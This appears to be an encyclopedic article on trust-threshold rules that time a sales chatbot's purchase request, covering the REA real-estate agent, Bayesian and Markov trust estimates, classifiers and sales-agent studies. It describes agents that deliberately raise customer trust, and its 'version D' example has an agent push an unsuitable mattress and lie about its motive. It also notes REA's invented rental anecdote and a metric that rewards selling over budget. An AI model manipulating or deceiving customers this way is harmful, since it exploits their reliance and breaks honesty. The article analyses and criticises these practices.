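# Trust-threshold triggers for sales requests in conversational agents

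## What a trust-threshold sales rule is

A trust-threshold sales rule determines when a conversational agent (a program that converses with people in text or speech) may ask a customer to buy, book, subscribe or pay. The agent keeps a running estimate of how much the customer trusts it and holds back the purchase request until the estimate reaches a level that the shop has set. Good salespeople have long waited in much the same way. Most of the disagreement over the rule arises because a program that tracks a customer's trust can also try to raise it.

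In an invented chat on a mattress shop's website, a customer writes that their old mattress gives them a sore shoulder, that they sleep on their side, and that they can spend £600. The agent asks whether anyone shares the bed, rather than sending a checkout link. The customer says they share it with a heavier partner and asks whether foam sags. The agent answers that the shop's cheapest foam model probably will within a few years under that weight, and suggests a £560 hybrid of springs and foam. The customer asks what happens if the shoulder still hurts. The agent explains that they can return the mattress within 60 nights, but that the shop charges £30 to collect it. "Good to know," the customer replies, "most places hide that." The agent waits until this point to ask whether it should order the hybrid, in a double, for delivery on Thursday.

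The shop had set the trust threshold for a sales request at 0.70. The customer's trust score was 0.40 after the first message, 0.55 after the question about foam, 0.66 after the question about the shoulder and 0.74 after the remark about the collection fee. The customer did not see the scores or the threshold.

The rule has three parts: a trust estimate, a threshold and an action. The trust estimate is the agent's own number, usually a probability between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that the customer trusts it. The threshold is the level that this number must reach, and the action is the purchase request. Write p_t for the estimate after the customer's t-th message and θ for the threshold. The agent then asks at the first t for which

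p_t ≥ θ.

In the mattress shop θ is 0.70, and the fourth message is the first to clear it.

That inequality has no term for fit, meaning how well the product meets the customer's stated needs and budget. An agent that followed it exactly would ask for the sale at a trust score of 0.74 even if the mattress was wrong for the customer's shoulder. The inequality also doesn't specify what the agent does while the score is too low. The agent might simply answer questions, or it might try to raise the score. And a score of 0.74 means little unless it is calibrated, so that about 74% of the customers who get that score trust the agent.

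### Trust and trustworthiness

Research on trust in machines relies heavily on two definitions. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which is about people at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a person's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, included machines as the trusted party and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose.

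*Trust Us*, a paper that compares the definitions of trust as an attitude and as a willingness, treats the two as distinct but connected. A person weighs their attitude toward the agent against the risk they perceive, then forms an intention to rely on it or not. The mattress customer might take the agent's word on a £20 pillow but want a second opinion on a £560 mattress, even though their opinion of the agent is the same in both cases. For a sales agent, then, trust is the customer's willingness to rely on it when they would lose something by being wrong. Mayer and colleagues add that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what for. A customer can sensibly trust the agent about springs but not about the shop's payment plan.

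The model by Mayer and colleagues also has a threshold: the truster acts if their trust is greater than the perceived risk of the situation. In a sale, the customer judges that risk, and the shop's 0.70 is at best a guess at a threshold that changes with the price, the returns policy and whatever else is at stake.

Trustworthiness is whether the agent in fact deserves the customer's reliance. Mayer and colleagues trace it to ability, benevolence and integrity, though their model uses the truster's perception of these qualities. Ability is the simplest to apply, because it depends on whether the agent knows enough about mattresses and side sleepers to give good advice. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and Mayer and colleagues point out that a party that puts profit above everything else would not normally qualify. The agent seems to show integrity when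 it mentions the £30 collection fee without being asked.

Benevolence is harder to apply to a sales agent. It is the extent to which the truster believes that the other party wants to do them good "aside from an egocentric profit motive", but the shop runs its agent to make a profit. Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. So a customer who wonders whether the agent means well is really wondering whether the shop built it to find the mattress that suits them or the one with the best margin.

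The gap between trust and trustworthiness matters in a sale because trust takes the place of checking. Customers can't try a mattress through a chat window, and few people can judge foam from a product page. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance in these conditions, where a complete understanding is impractical. A customer who trusts the agent has less reason to read reviews or try a second shop. That saves time if the agent deserves the trust. But if the customer's trust exceeds what the system can do, which Lee and See call overtrust, the customer skips checks that would have helped.

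A trust-threshold rule measures only one side of this gap. Unless the customer catches a mistake, an agent that gives bad advice can reach 0.74 as easily as one that gives good advice. Lee and See tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", but a shop that earns money only when the number passes 0.70 has an incentive to aim for greater trust.

Gulati and Oliver (2026) make a similar but broader complaint in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* They argue that the word "trust" covers both the psychological process by which people come to rely on a chatbot and the standards a chatbot would have to meet to deserve that reliance. They think people often rely on a chatbot more because its conversation is fluent and sounds human than because it has demonstrated any merit. They suggest thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives come from the organisation that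 deploys them. This is a contestable analogy for a general-purpose assistant, but it literally describes the mattress agent's job.

### Why sellers wait, and what changes when software does it

Human sellers also wait before asking for a sale, mostly for sensible reasons. A customer who is asked too early is more likely to refuse, and the seller then has to argue against the refusal. The size of the purchase also matters. In *SPIN Selling*, Rackham sets out to explain why closing techniques, the standard ways of pressing a customer to decide, work in small sales but fail in larger ones. According to *Rapport building in authentic B2B sales interactions*, sellers in business-to-business sales first build rapport, a harmonious relationship in which the two sides feel connected or alike, and aim from the first meeting to win a long-term customer.

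Bickmore and Cassell (2000), in *How about this weather?*, note that trust in the salesperson matters most in major purchases such as real estate. Small talk helps build that trust, they say, because it creates rapport and lets the seller show some expertise. In *Relational Agents* (2001), they add that the buyer and the real estate agent must get along for weeks or months before the sale closes. They also describe the slow progress from greetings through small talk to business as a way for strangers to test whether they want to go further. The delay also gives the buyer time to learn what sort of person the seller is.

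In *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg lists six advantages that computers have over human persuaders, including persistence, the ability to store and use huge volumes of data, and ease of scaling. All three change what it means to wait for a user's trust before making a sales request.

A conversational agent differs from a human salesperson in persistence, memory and scale. A salesperson who spends forty minutes with one customer loses others who walk in and leave, which limits how long they will cultivate anybody. For the mattress shop, ten more turns of chat cost almost nothing. The agent can also resume a conversation from three weeks ago at the line where the customer hesitated, and the shop can search every past chat for the remarks after which trust estimates rose. A pushy salesperson affects one shop's customers that day, whereas a badly chosen threshold affects every customer who opens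 the chat window.

The customer and the agent also have unequal knowledge of each other. Lee and See write that trust between people has a certain symmetry, since each side is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, but they find no such symmetry between people and machines. They reviewed studies of autopilots and process controllers, which kept no record of what the operator thought of them. The mattress agent keeps such a record and updates it with every message, while the customer has no comparable information about the agent.

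### Four versions of the rule

Shops could fill in the open parts of the rule in many ways, but four versions cover most of the range, from widely acceptable to hard to defend.

In version A the agent waits until it has answered the customer's questions and knows that the product fits. It finds out about the side sleeping, the partner's weight and the £600 budget, checks the hybrid against all three, addresses the worry about the shoulder, and then asks for the sale. The trust estimate has little effect on when it asks. A customer who gets good answers will often trust the agent, but the agent would answer the questions first even if its estimate were already 0.9. If nothing under £600 suits the couple, the agent tells them so and doesn't ask for a sale. The shop could lose some trust as well as the sale, but Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022) argue in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*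 that agents used for buying and booking should reduce the user's trust where relevant, because excessive trust makes people complacent about what the agent recommends.

Version B waits for trust without trying to raise it. The agent answers the customer's questions and makes its request when the trust estimate reaches 0.70. Good answers tend to raise trust anyway, so version B can be hard to tell apart from an agent that tries to raise it. One test is to imagine switching the estimate off. In version B, the agent would give the same answers, and only the timing of the request would change. The weakness of version B is that the agent may ask too early when a customer already trusts it. If a friend has recommended the shop and the estimate starts at 0.80, the agent may ask at once, before it has heard about the heavier partner, and sell the couple the foam mattress that sags.

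Under version C, the agent deliberately raises trust by truthful means and then asks. When its trust estimate is 0.66, it looks for a true statement that will raise it. It mentions the £30 collection fee because the shop's records show that customers warm to a seller who admits a drawback. An agent running version B might have written the same sentence, and reading it leaves the customer no worse informed, but the version C agent chose it for its effect on trust. An agent that chooses statements this way will also tend to leave out true ones that would lower trust, such as the guarantee's exclusion of shallow dips in the surface, unless the customer asks. Version C doesn't require the agent to check fit either, though a shop can add that condition.

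Version D raises trust on purpose, conceals the rule, and asks for the sale when the customer is least likely to check, whether or not the product fits. Suppose the shop is overstocked with extra-firm mattresses, a poor choice for a side sleeper with a bad shoulder. The agent praises the customer's questions, asks about the new baby, and criticizes a model that is out of stock anyway. It has learned that this customer stops asking questions late in the evening. At 11:40 p.m., with the trust estimate at 0.90, it recommends the extra-firm mattress and offers to place the order. If the customer asks why it made the recommendation at that moment, it replies that it is only trying to help.

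Version D has several faults, and a real system might have only some of them. For example, an agent could say only true things about a mattress that suits the customer and still hide that it was tracking their trust.

Customers sometimes cannot tell the versions apart. The opening chat is consistent with A, B and C, and also with D if the surplus in the warehouse happened to be the hybrid. To distinguish them, one has to examine how the agent chooses its words and timing, or what it does when the product does not suit the customer.

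### Trust, readiness to buy and willingness to talk

The threshold applies to a number that the shop calls trust, but the number may measure something else, such as readiness to buy or willingness to keep talking.

Lee and See distinguish beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour for this reason. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and the first doesn't always lead to the second. The mattress customer may trust the agent completely and still not buy, because they are moving house in the spring and don't yet know the size of the bedroom. Mayer and colleagues point out that people also cooperate without trust when some outside control protects them or when they have no alternative. A customer who doubts everything the agent says may still order the hybrid because of the 60 nights. The number of messages isn't a clear sign of trust either, since a customer may send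 twenty because they enjoy the chat or because they don't believe the answers.

Systems confuse these quantities partly because trust is hard to observe. Dubiel and colleagues call recording and measuring it a highly complex task, and say this is why researchers often study it alongside reliance. A shop is in a worse position than a researcher because it has full records of who bought and how long each chat lasted, but almost none of who trusted the agent. If its developers train the trust estimate on purchases, the estimate will be a sales forecast, and the agent will ask whenever the customer seems likely to say yes, for whatever reason. If they train it on chat length, the agent will ask talkative people. This confusion has existed since the technique began. In REA, an early research agent for selling homes, the measure of closeness to the user rose "simply by doing small talk", as Bickmore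 and Cassell put it, and after many of REA's remarks any reply was enough to move the dialogue on.

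## The first working version: the real-estate agent REA

REA, short for Real Estate Agent, was a life-sized animated woman projected on a screen at the MIT Media Lab. She interviewed visitors about the home they wanted. Each visitor stood in front of the screen and spoke into a microphone while two cameras tracked their head and hands. Timothy Bickmore and Justine Cassell gave REA a planner that mixed small talk with an estate agent's usual questions and held back the delicate ones until the program's measure of closeness had risen far enough. The most delicate subject was money, so the threshold controlled when REA asked "What can you afford?", a question that comes earlier in a sale than the purchase request.

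### Why the question about money had to wait

The idea of waiting came from two theories about how people interact. In social penetration theory, people in a growing relationship exchange information, starting with harmless subjects and moving gradually to private ones. The exchange has a breadth (how many subjects they have covered) and a depth (how private those subjects are). When one person discloses something, the other tends to reply with something similarly personal.

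The other theory concerns face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the good standing a person claims in an encounter. Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness divides face into a wish for esteem and a wish for autonomy. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. The size of the threat depends on the power one person has over the other, the social distance between them, and how much the act imposes. Asking someone for information, for instance, threatens face more than telling them news.

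*Negotiated Collusion* (2003), the fuller account of REA, adds two threats that Cassell and Bickmore thought the politeness theory had missed. One is a topic too private for the relationship, as when a stranger asks how much money you have in the bank. The other is a topic unrelated to what was just said, as when you tell an office mate about an alarming subway ride and they ask if you want coffee. An estate agent who starts by asking about the client's budget risks seeming both intrusive and abrupt.

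### How REA chose its next remark

In the 2001 version, Bickmore and Cassell described closeness as a single number. Each topic had a fixed closeness that REA had to reach before raising it. The fuller account splits the number into three, each between 0 and 1:

familiarity depth = highest minimum invasiveness of any topic raised so far ÷ highest maximum invasiveness of any topic REA can raise

familiarity breadth = topics already discussed ÷ all topics REA can discuss

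solidarity = moves REA has made ÷ all moves REA can make

A move is one question, statement or story from REA's stock, and invasiveness is a score the designers gave each topic in advance, low for the weather and high for finance. Solidarity means like-mindedness. Cassell and Bickmore wanted to base it on how closely the visitor's values matched REA's, but they could not learn those values in a short interview. They counted moves instead, because solidarity between people tends to rise with the number of times they interact.

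Before each remark, the planner works out how much face threat every possible move carries:

threat = G₁ × max(D − depth, 0) + G₂ × I + G₃ × (1 − C)

Here D is the depth that the move's topic requires, so the first term is the shortfall in closeness. I is the threat in telling a story, asking a question or making a statement, and it drops to zero once solidarity passes a set minimum. C is 1 if the move shares a topic with the current conversation and 0 if the two have nothing in common. The three Gs are weights. REA also tracked breadth, but the sum doesn't include it.

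The planner then scores the moves. A move gains points if it serves an unmet goal, such as finding out how many bedrooms the visitor needs, or concerns something anyone in the room would know about. It loses points in proportion to its face threat. REA makes the highest-scoring move that is logically possible and clears a cut-off. If no move clears it, the planner lowers the cut-off and tries again.

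Another rule produces small talk. When a question needs more closeness than REA has with the user, the planner transfers some of the question's score to moves that would build that closeness, and a remark about the laboratory or the weather may then score highest. Because REA tries to raise closeness so that it can ask its question, it is not an example of version B, in which the agent waits for trust without trying to raise it.

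Bickmore's doctoral thesis (2003) lists the weights. Suppose that money requires a depth of 0.7 and REA has reached 0.6. The shortfall of 0.1 is multiplied by 5, then by −1.5, which lowers the question's score by 0.75. That is slightly more than the 0.70 that a single top-priority goal can add directly. The closeness requirement therefore works as a heavy penalty, which large enough contributions from elsewhere in the network could overcome. A designer can also switch it off by changing the weight of −1.5 to 0, as in the thesis's "goal-oriented" setting, where REA's second question is what the visitor can afford.

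### From Boston prices to the budget

*External Manifestations of Trustworthiness in the Interface* (Cassell and Bickmore, 2000) prints one of REA's interviews, including the visitor's replies. REA begins by complaining about the microphone and apologising for its voice, which it blames on an engineer. It asks whether the visitor is one of the laboratory's sponsors and whether they came to the last sponsor meeting. The visitor replies that they attended for two days. REA says it found the meeting so exhausting that it started to lose its voice.

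By this point REA has built enough closeness with the visitor to ask routine questions about housing, and it learns that the visitor wants two bedrooms and one bath in Cambridge, near the subway. It isn't yet close enough to ask about money, so it first remarks, "You know, Boston is certainly more expensive than it used to be." The visitor replies that the Bay Area has become much more expensive too. REA says, "Really?" and then asks, "Anyway, what can you afford?" The visitor says $200,000 and, when REA asks next about a down payment, agrees to fifteen percent.

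The remark about Boston adds a little closeness and moves the conversation to prices, so that REA does not ask about the visitor's budget straight after discussing bathrooms.

Bickmore's thesis prints the running values for a longer interview, in which REA makes six remarks between the housing questions and the money questions.

| Point in the interview | Depth | Breadth | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
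| After five opening remarks about the weather and Boston | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| After four questions about housing | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| After six more remarks, mostly about the laboratory | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| After two questions about money | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The values in the solidarity column are consistent with a stock of 30 moves. The value is 0.50 just before the question about money because REA has made 15 of those moves by then.

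None of these figures is a probability, so nobody could check their calibration as one could for a trust estimate. A depth of 0.70 means only that REA has raised a topic of a certain invasiveness. Cassell and Bickmore considered a planner based on probabilities but rejected it because they thought estimating the costs and probabilities would be extremely subjective.

The three formulas count only topics and moves, so the figures also leave out how the visitor responded. An insult in reply to the remark about Boston's awful winters would have added as much closeness as a laugh. Closeness also could not fall, because the planner was built on the assumption that nothing REA did would reduce familiarity. Cassell and Bickmore defended ignoring the content of many replies by arguing that much human small talk works similarly, with the timing of the turns mattering more than what anyone says. That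 may be true of how people build rapport, but ignoring this content is a weakness in a measure of rapport, because REA could not detect when its small talk had failed.

### The first experiment

Bickmore and Cassell tested whether small talk had any effect by comparing two versions of REA, one that asked only about housing and one that asked the same questions and added small talk. They recruited 18 people, mostly students, to play someone looking to rent a flat in the Boston area. A hidden human operator ran both versions, following scripts that matched the planner's output, so that faulty speech recognition would not affect the results. The participants believed they were talking to a computer.

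REA asked each participant how much they could pay, and the operator used the answer to set the prices. The first flat had twice as many bedrooms as the participant wanted and cost twice their budget, and REA called the price firm. The second had the right number of bedrooms and cost 50% more than the budget, but REA called the price negotiable. Participants then filled in a questionnaire that measured trust by having them rate REA on a standard set of scales, such as one from candid to deceptive.

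The payment measure was

(Z − X) / (Y − X),

where X is the budget that the participant disclosed, Y is the asking price of the second flat, and Z is the most that the participant said they would pay for it. Someone with a budget of $1,000 a month would see a flat at $1,500. If they were willing to pay $1,200, they scored 200/500, or 40%. A participant who stuck to the budget scored 0%, and one who accepted the full price scored 100%.

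Small talk raised trust among extroverts but had essentially no effect on trust among introverts, and this difference between the groups was statistically significant (F = 4.5, p < .05). Extroverts who heard no small talk trusted REA less than introverts did, and small talk brought them up to about the introverts' level. Small talk had no significant effect on how much people would pay. Bickmore and Cassell had expected trust and payment to rise together, and they suggested that other factors might have influenced the price.

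Dividing the 18 participants by script and personality leaves four groups of only four or five people on average, so the trust result is fragile and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on payment. *Negotiated Collusion* reports the same design with 31 participants, who probably include the original 18. The trust result was similar (F = 5.0, p < .05), and small talk again had no significant effect on payment.

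In the larger group, participants who heard small talk also rated REA as more knowledgeable and better informed, although both versions had the same information and the same two flats to offer. They thought REA was more competent even though it was no more trustworthy. The small-talk version took 48 turns, compared with 36 for the other, and Cassell and Bickmore acknowledged that the extra time with REA might explain part of the effect.

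The experiment also did not test whether it helps to wait for a closeness threshold, as REA was designed to do. In the scripts that Bickmore's thesis reproduces, both versions of REA ask about the rent last, after all the questions about bedrooms, closets and style. The two groups therefore heard different amounts of small talk, but the rent question came at the same point among the housing questions.

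### The follow-up by telephone

In the follow-up, 58 people talked to REA either face to face on a screen or by telephone while looking at pictures of the flats. In *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, Bickmore and Cassell reported that the earlier conclusion about trust "needs to be revised". Extroverts again trusted REA more when it made small talk, but only face to face, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (F = 3.96, p < .06). According to Bickmore's thesis, the face-to-face part was the initial study and colleagues added the telephone part afterwards, so the follow-up was not an independent replication.

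Bickmore and Cassell looked at the groups separately and found that most of the difference came from people who met REA on the screen without small talk. In that condition, introverts had unusually high trust in REA and extroverts had unusually low trust. REA's stiff posture, rare smiles and frequent glances away made it seem introverted, and the lack of small talk strengthened that impression. Bickmore and Cassell concluded that people may simply have trusted an agent whose personality resembled their own. If so, small talk raised extroverts' trust mainly by reducing the mismatch between REA's apparent personality and theirs.

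Payment followed a different pattern, with extroverts offering more for the flat when they saw REA and introverts offering more over the telephone (F = 3.41, p < .08). This is weak evidence by the usual standard, and Bickmore and Cassell found it hard to explain, especially since trust did not seem to play a role. They suggested, among other explanations, that participants had little at stake because they were pretending to rent cartoon flats. In his thesis, Bickmore goes further and calls real-estate sales a poor setting for measuring what such agents can do, since few people will buy a house from one in a laboratory. Later experiments with more realistic purchases are better evidence on whether trust increases sales.

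The interviews afterwards are more informative than the payment figures. Some participants enjoyed the chat, while one called it "creepy" and another said it felt "so manipulative". A third liked REA's jokes about Boston rents because they made it sound "on your side". In one of those jokes, just after quoting the price of the first flat, REA said that it had rented out an apartment downtown for $4,200 a month and that you'd think the floors were gold-plated. REA had made up the rental, and it went on to offer the participant a flat at 50% over their budget. This script would have broken version C of the sales rule, which permits an agent to raise trust only by truthful means.

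### What the designers said about ethics

Cassell and Bickmore's 2000 article on trustworthiness covers how to make people trust a technology, but not how to make the technology deserve that trust. For the latter, they told designers, "your morals can really be your only guide". They wrote for readers who were good people and whose products did what they promised.

They expected that some people would misuse the research, but they did not believe that signals of trustworthiness could trick users out of their credit card numbers any better than a stranger on the street could. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which argues that greetings and small talk make people judge a technology more reliable and competent. A stranger who seemed more reliable and competent would presumably get more card numbers.

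REA's designers also admitted to some early unease about whether small talk was a trick. Watching people use the system reassured them, because nobody seemed to think REA was a new kind of human. But a visitor can know that REA is a program and still not realise that it mentioned Boston prices to lead up to a question about their budget.

Cassell and Bickmore went further in *Negotiated Collusion*, writing that users should know which cues an agent relies on so that they can hide their personality or goals from it, as they might from another person. Bickmore's thesis also warns that agents that earn people's trust over time could give marketers a more powerful means of persuasion than passive advertising. Cassell and Bickmore left open when an agent should try to manipulate its relationship with a user and which techniques it should be allowed to use, but they wanted answers before such agents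 became widespread.

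## Estimating trust from a conversation

A trust estimate has to rise and fall with the customer's replies, unlike REA's closeness number. The agent therefore needs a way to decide how much each message should change the estimate.

### Updating the estimate after each message

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A trust estimate of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. After each message, the agent multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

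new odds = old odds × P(message | trust) / P(message | no trust)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a customer who trusts the agent would send such a message, divided by the same probability for a customer who doesn't. If 60% of trusting customers volunteer their budget and 20% of the others do, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 raises the trust estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. To convert odds into a probability, the agent divides the odds by one plus the odds.

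Suppose another customer comes to the mattress shop and the agent starts with a trust estimate of 0.30. The customer volunteers a budget, asks a follow-up question, challenges a claim about springs, and then mentions sleeping badly since their divorce.

| Message | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Trust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Volunteers a budget | 3 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
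| Asks a follow-up question | 1.5 | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| Challenges a claim | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Shares a personal detail | 3 | 2.89 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the agent may ask for the sale after the fourth message.

The ratios and the starting figure are invented. To measure the ratios, the shop would have to count how often trusting and distrusting customers send each kind of message, so it would first need to know which customers trust it.

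The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a trust model to data from 16 people in an online robot-delivery task and estimated a 0.94 probability that a person began with low trust, possibly because the robot had failed during practice. If the mattress agent's estimate started at 0.06 instead of 0.30, the same four messages would raise it only to 0.30.

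Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each message is independent evidence. But a customer who volunteers a budget may just be talkative, and talkative people are more likely to mention a divorce whether or not they trust the agent. Mentioning the divorce should then count for less than it would on its own. If its ratio is 1.2 instead of 3, the final estimate is 0.54 and the agent keeps waiting.

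### Letting trust change between messages

The calculation so far treats trust as a fixed fact that the agent gradually discovers. A hidden Markov model lets it change. In the simplest version, the customer is always in one of two states, trusting or not trusting. The agent can't see the state, and the customer may switch between messages. Before it reads each new message, the agent therefore adjusts its estimate p for a possible switch:

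p′ = p × s + (1 − p) × g

Here s is the probability that a customer who trusts the agent still trusts it one turn later, and g is the probability that a customer who does not trust it has started to by then. The agent then updates p′ with the likelihood ratio as before.

Suppose s is 0.85 and g is 0.10, which are also invented numbers. The same four messages now give estimates of 0.56, 0.62, 0.39 and 0.66, and the agent doesn't ask. Between messages the estimate drifts toward 0.40, the level at which gains and losses of trust balance, so the budget the customer volunteered three messages ago now counts for less.

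People seem to lose trust more easily than they gain it. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026), 30 people read week-long logs of an AI assistant and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes about how much it should do on its own, and rose by 1.27 when it started respecting them again. In one set of logs, the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well again. Average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though the readers rated the last action as appropriate.

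That experiment also shows that the chance of a switch depends on what the agent does. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) criticises plain hidden Markov models for leaving this out. An input-output hidden Markov model, such as the one in *When To Seek Help* (2024), adds inputs that can affect the hidden state. For a shop, one input might be whether the agent has just mentioned the £30 collection fee.

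An agent can plan using a model that predicts how its actions affect trust. Chen et al. (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that maintains a probability distribution over its human partner's trust and "may actively modulate the human's trust" for the team's long-term reward. A shop could move its sales agent from version B of the rule to version C in the same way, by using the model that estimates trust after a remark to choose the remark it predicts will raise trust most.

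However, one set of probabilities won't fit every customer. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) found three types of people, based on how their trust in a robot changed over time: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. Their model learns each person's parameters from experience with that person, but an agent selling mattresses may have only four messages to learn from.

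### Training a classifier

Developers don't have to choose ratios by hand if they have examples in which they know, or think they know, whether the person trusted the agent. They can use these examples to train a classifier, a program that learns which features predict trust and then estimates the probability that each new person trusts the agent.

Islam, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting User Trust in Customer-Service Chatbots*, used 122 survey responses to train classifiers to predict whether a person said they would share personal information with a chatbot. Of the respondents, 55 said they would. The features were age, gender, occupation, how often the person used chatbots, how satisfied they were, and which industries' chatbots they had used. The best classifier was right for 88% of a held-out fifth of the sample, or about 22 of 25 people. The two weaker classifiers, at 84%,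 got only one more person wrong.

Islam and colleagues also proposed a threshold, but unlike the sales rule, theirs acts on low trust. If the probability of trust is below 0.35, the chatbot hands the customer over to a human. This is more cautious, since a customer wrongly classified as distrustful still gets to talk to a person. The classifier couldn't time the sales request in the mattress chat, though, because none of its features come from the conversation, so it would give the same probability after the fourth message as before the first.

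An earlier classifier estimated trust at each step of an interaction. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, used data from 308 people who each made 12 decisions in a business game with help from an automated adviser and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 at every step. The classifier predicted these ratings from the player's traits, the difficulty and length of the task, and how forcefully the adviser had stepped in. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.533, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. Its agreement with the players' ratings was 0.363, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kraus and colleagues considered this good enough to be useful because even people find trust hard to judge, but it is weak support for a rule that depends on the difference between 0.66 and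 0.74.

### Asking a language model for a score

A shop that already runs its agent on a language model can estimate trust more cheaply by giving a model the transcript and asking how likely the customer is to trust the agent. This method needs no labelled examples, and the model can take into account what the customer wrote.

The main evidence on such scores is discouraging. Oh and colleagues had two language models rate how much simulated users would trust various AI assistants. The ratings mostly followed how well the assistant had done its task (a correlation of 0.70) and largely failed to reflect whether it had done more or less than the user wanted. One assistant, Claude Opus 5, scored 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable, although it matched the user's preferred level of involvement only 52.4% of the time. In the human experiment, such mismatches made trust collapse. A language model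 might therefore give a high trust score to a mattress agent that gave excellent advice but then lost the customer's trust by putting the hybrid in the basket without asking.

Language models have also had trouble following a person's state of mind over a whole conversation. In *PersuasiveToM* (2025), they correctly answered every question about the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person being persuaded in only a small portion of dialogues. Newer models may do better, but when a language model judged whether texts would seem credible in *Beyond Belief* (2026), its trust scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.222).

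The prompt's wording can at least make the score more cautious. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting customers by buying intent into five classes, including "potential interest" and "perfunctory", which is for people who give minimal, disengaged replies. The model must ignore the salesperson's claims and choose the less committed class when it is unsure. This prompt measures readiness to buy, but a shop could use similar instructions to estimate trust.

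### Willingness and customer profiles

A single trust score can hide differences that matter to a seller. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (Hentona, Baba et al., 2024) separates a customer's willingness to keep talking, to give information, and to accept the seller's goal of a purchase. Five people with sales experience posed as a chatbot and tried to sell fictional wireless earphones, priced from 11,000 to 33,000 yen, to 109 Japanese speakers who could leave at any time. Each customer then rated the effect of each seller message on each kind of willingness as positive, neutral or negative.

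The customers gave positive marks for willingness to keep talking 54.1% of the time, and gave them least often for willingness to accept the seller's goal. Their stated intention to buy rose after 63 of the 109 chats. This change had almost no correlation with the share of positive marks, but customers who gave more negative marks tended to show less improvement. Intention to buy is not the same as trust, and nobody in the experiment spent any money. But if trust works the same way, a sign of irritation should change the estimate a lot, while a friendly reply should barely change it.

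Hentona and colleagues used the marks to train sales chatbots, which they tested on 48 people. A version of GPT-3.5 trained only on the successful chats raised the intention to buy in 23% of conversations. Adding the willingness marks brought this to 33%. A third version, which also followed a schedule, reached 44%. It focused on keeping the customer talking for the first three turns, on getting information for the next three, and on the purchase after that. GPT-4o, with no such training or schedule, reached 58% in fewer turns. None of these chatbots estimated the customer's willingness during the chat, and the scheduled one changed its focus based only on the number of turns.

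CSI, a sales agent described by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents*, keeps a short profile of the customer. After each message, a language model rewrites the profile, keeping what is still relevant and noting what is missing. The agent uses the profile to choose its next action, such as asking about preferences, narrowing down the product category, suggesting an item or persuading the customer. CSI has no trust estimate or threshold, but the profile serves a similar purpose by determining when the agent stops asking questions and starts selling.

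Kim and colleagues measured how often a customer accepted an item and what share of the accepted items cost more than the customer's budget. They called the second figure the Sales-Win-Rate and treated a higher value as better. By that measure, selling the first mattress customer the £560 hybrid would be worse than selling them one for £800.

The profile had its clearest effect on the share of sales that went over budget. For electronics, that share rose from 50.0% without the profile to 79.1% with it, while the share of customers to whom CSI sold something barely changed, from 50.1% to 50.3%. For clothing, both figures rose. An accurate profile can therefore help an agent sell over a customer's stated budget without helping it find more products that the customer will accept.

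These customers were language models playing characters that Kim and colleagues had built from Amazon reviews. Human judges agreed with the simulated customers' decisions about 90% of the time or more, but they were judging someone else's purchase, and no real money was at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that if simulated customers resist pressure less than real ones do, an agent that learns from them will learn to apply pressure. Simulated customers may also be easier to read than real ones. In *SmartSalesBench* (2026), which ran 3,600 simulated sales conversations, the purchase intent of buyers and non-buyers diverged at about the fourth turn, but a shop can't assume that its real customers will separate as clearly.

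### What the labels measure

Nobody can observe trust directly, so every classifier learns a substitute. Islam and colleagues used a survey answer about sharing personal data, and Kraus and colleagues used a rating given during a game. In *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020) write that trust questionnaires interrupt the interaction, so researchers can't give them often enough to follow changes in trust. A statement such as "the system is suspicious" can also plant that idea in the person's mind. Li and colleagues suggest asking open questions within the conversation instead, such as what the person thinks of the system's performance. They had worked out how to word these questions but not how to score the answers.

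Another approach is to deliberately create trust or distrust. For *Trust-UBA* (2020), researchers in Argentina told people that earlier users had rated a voice assistant either 4.9 or 1.4 out of 5. The assistant with the low rating then gave wrong answers to 6 of its 12 difficult questions. Most people trusted the low-rated assistant less, so the researchers had recordings of people speaking to an assistant they had reason to trust or distrust.

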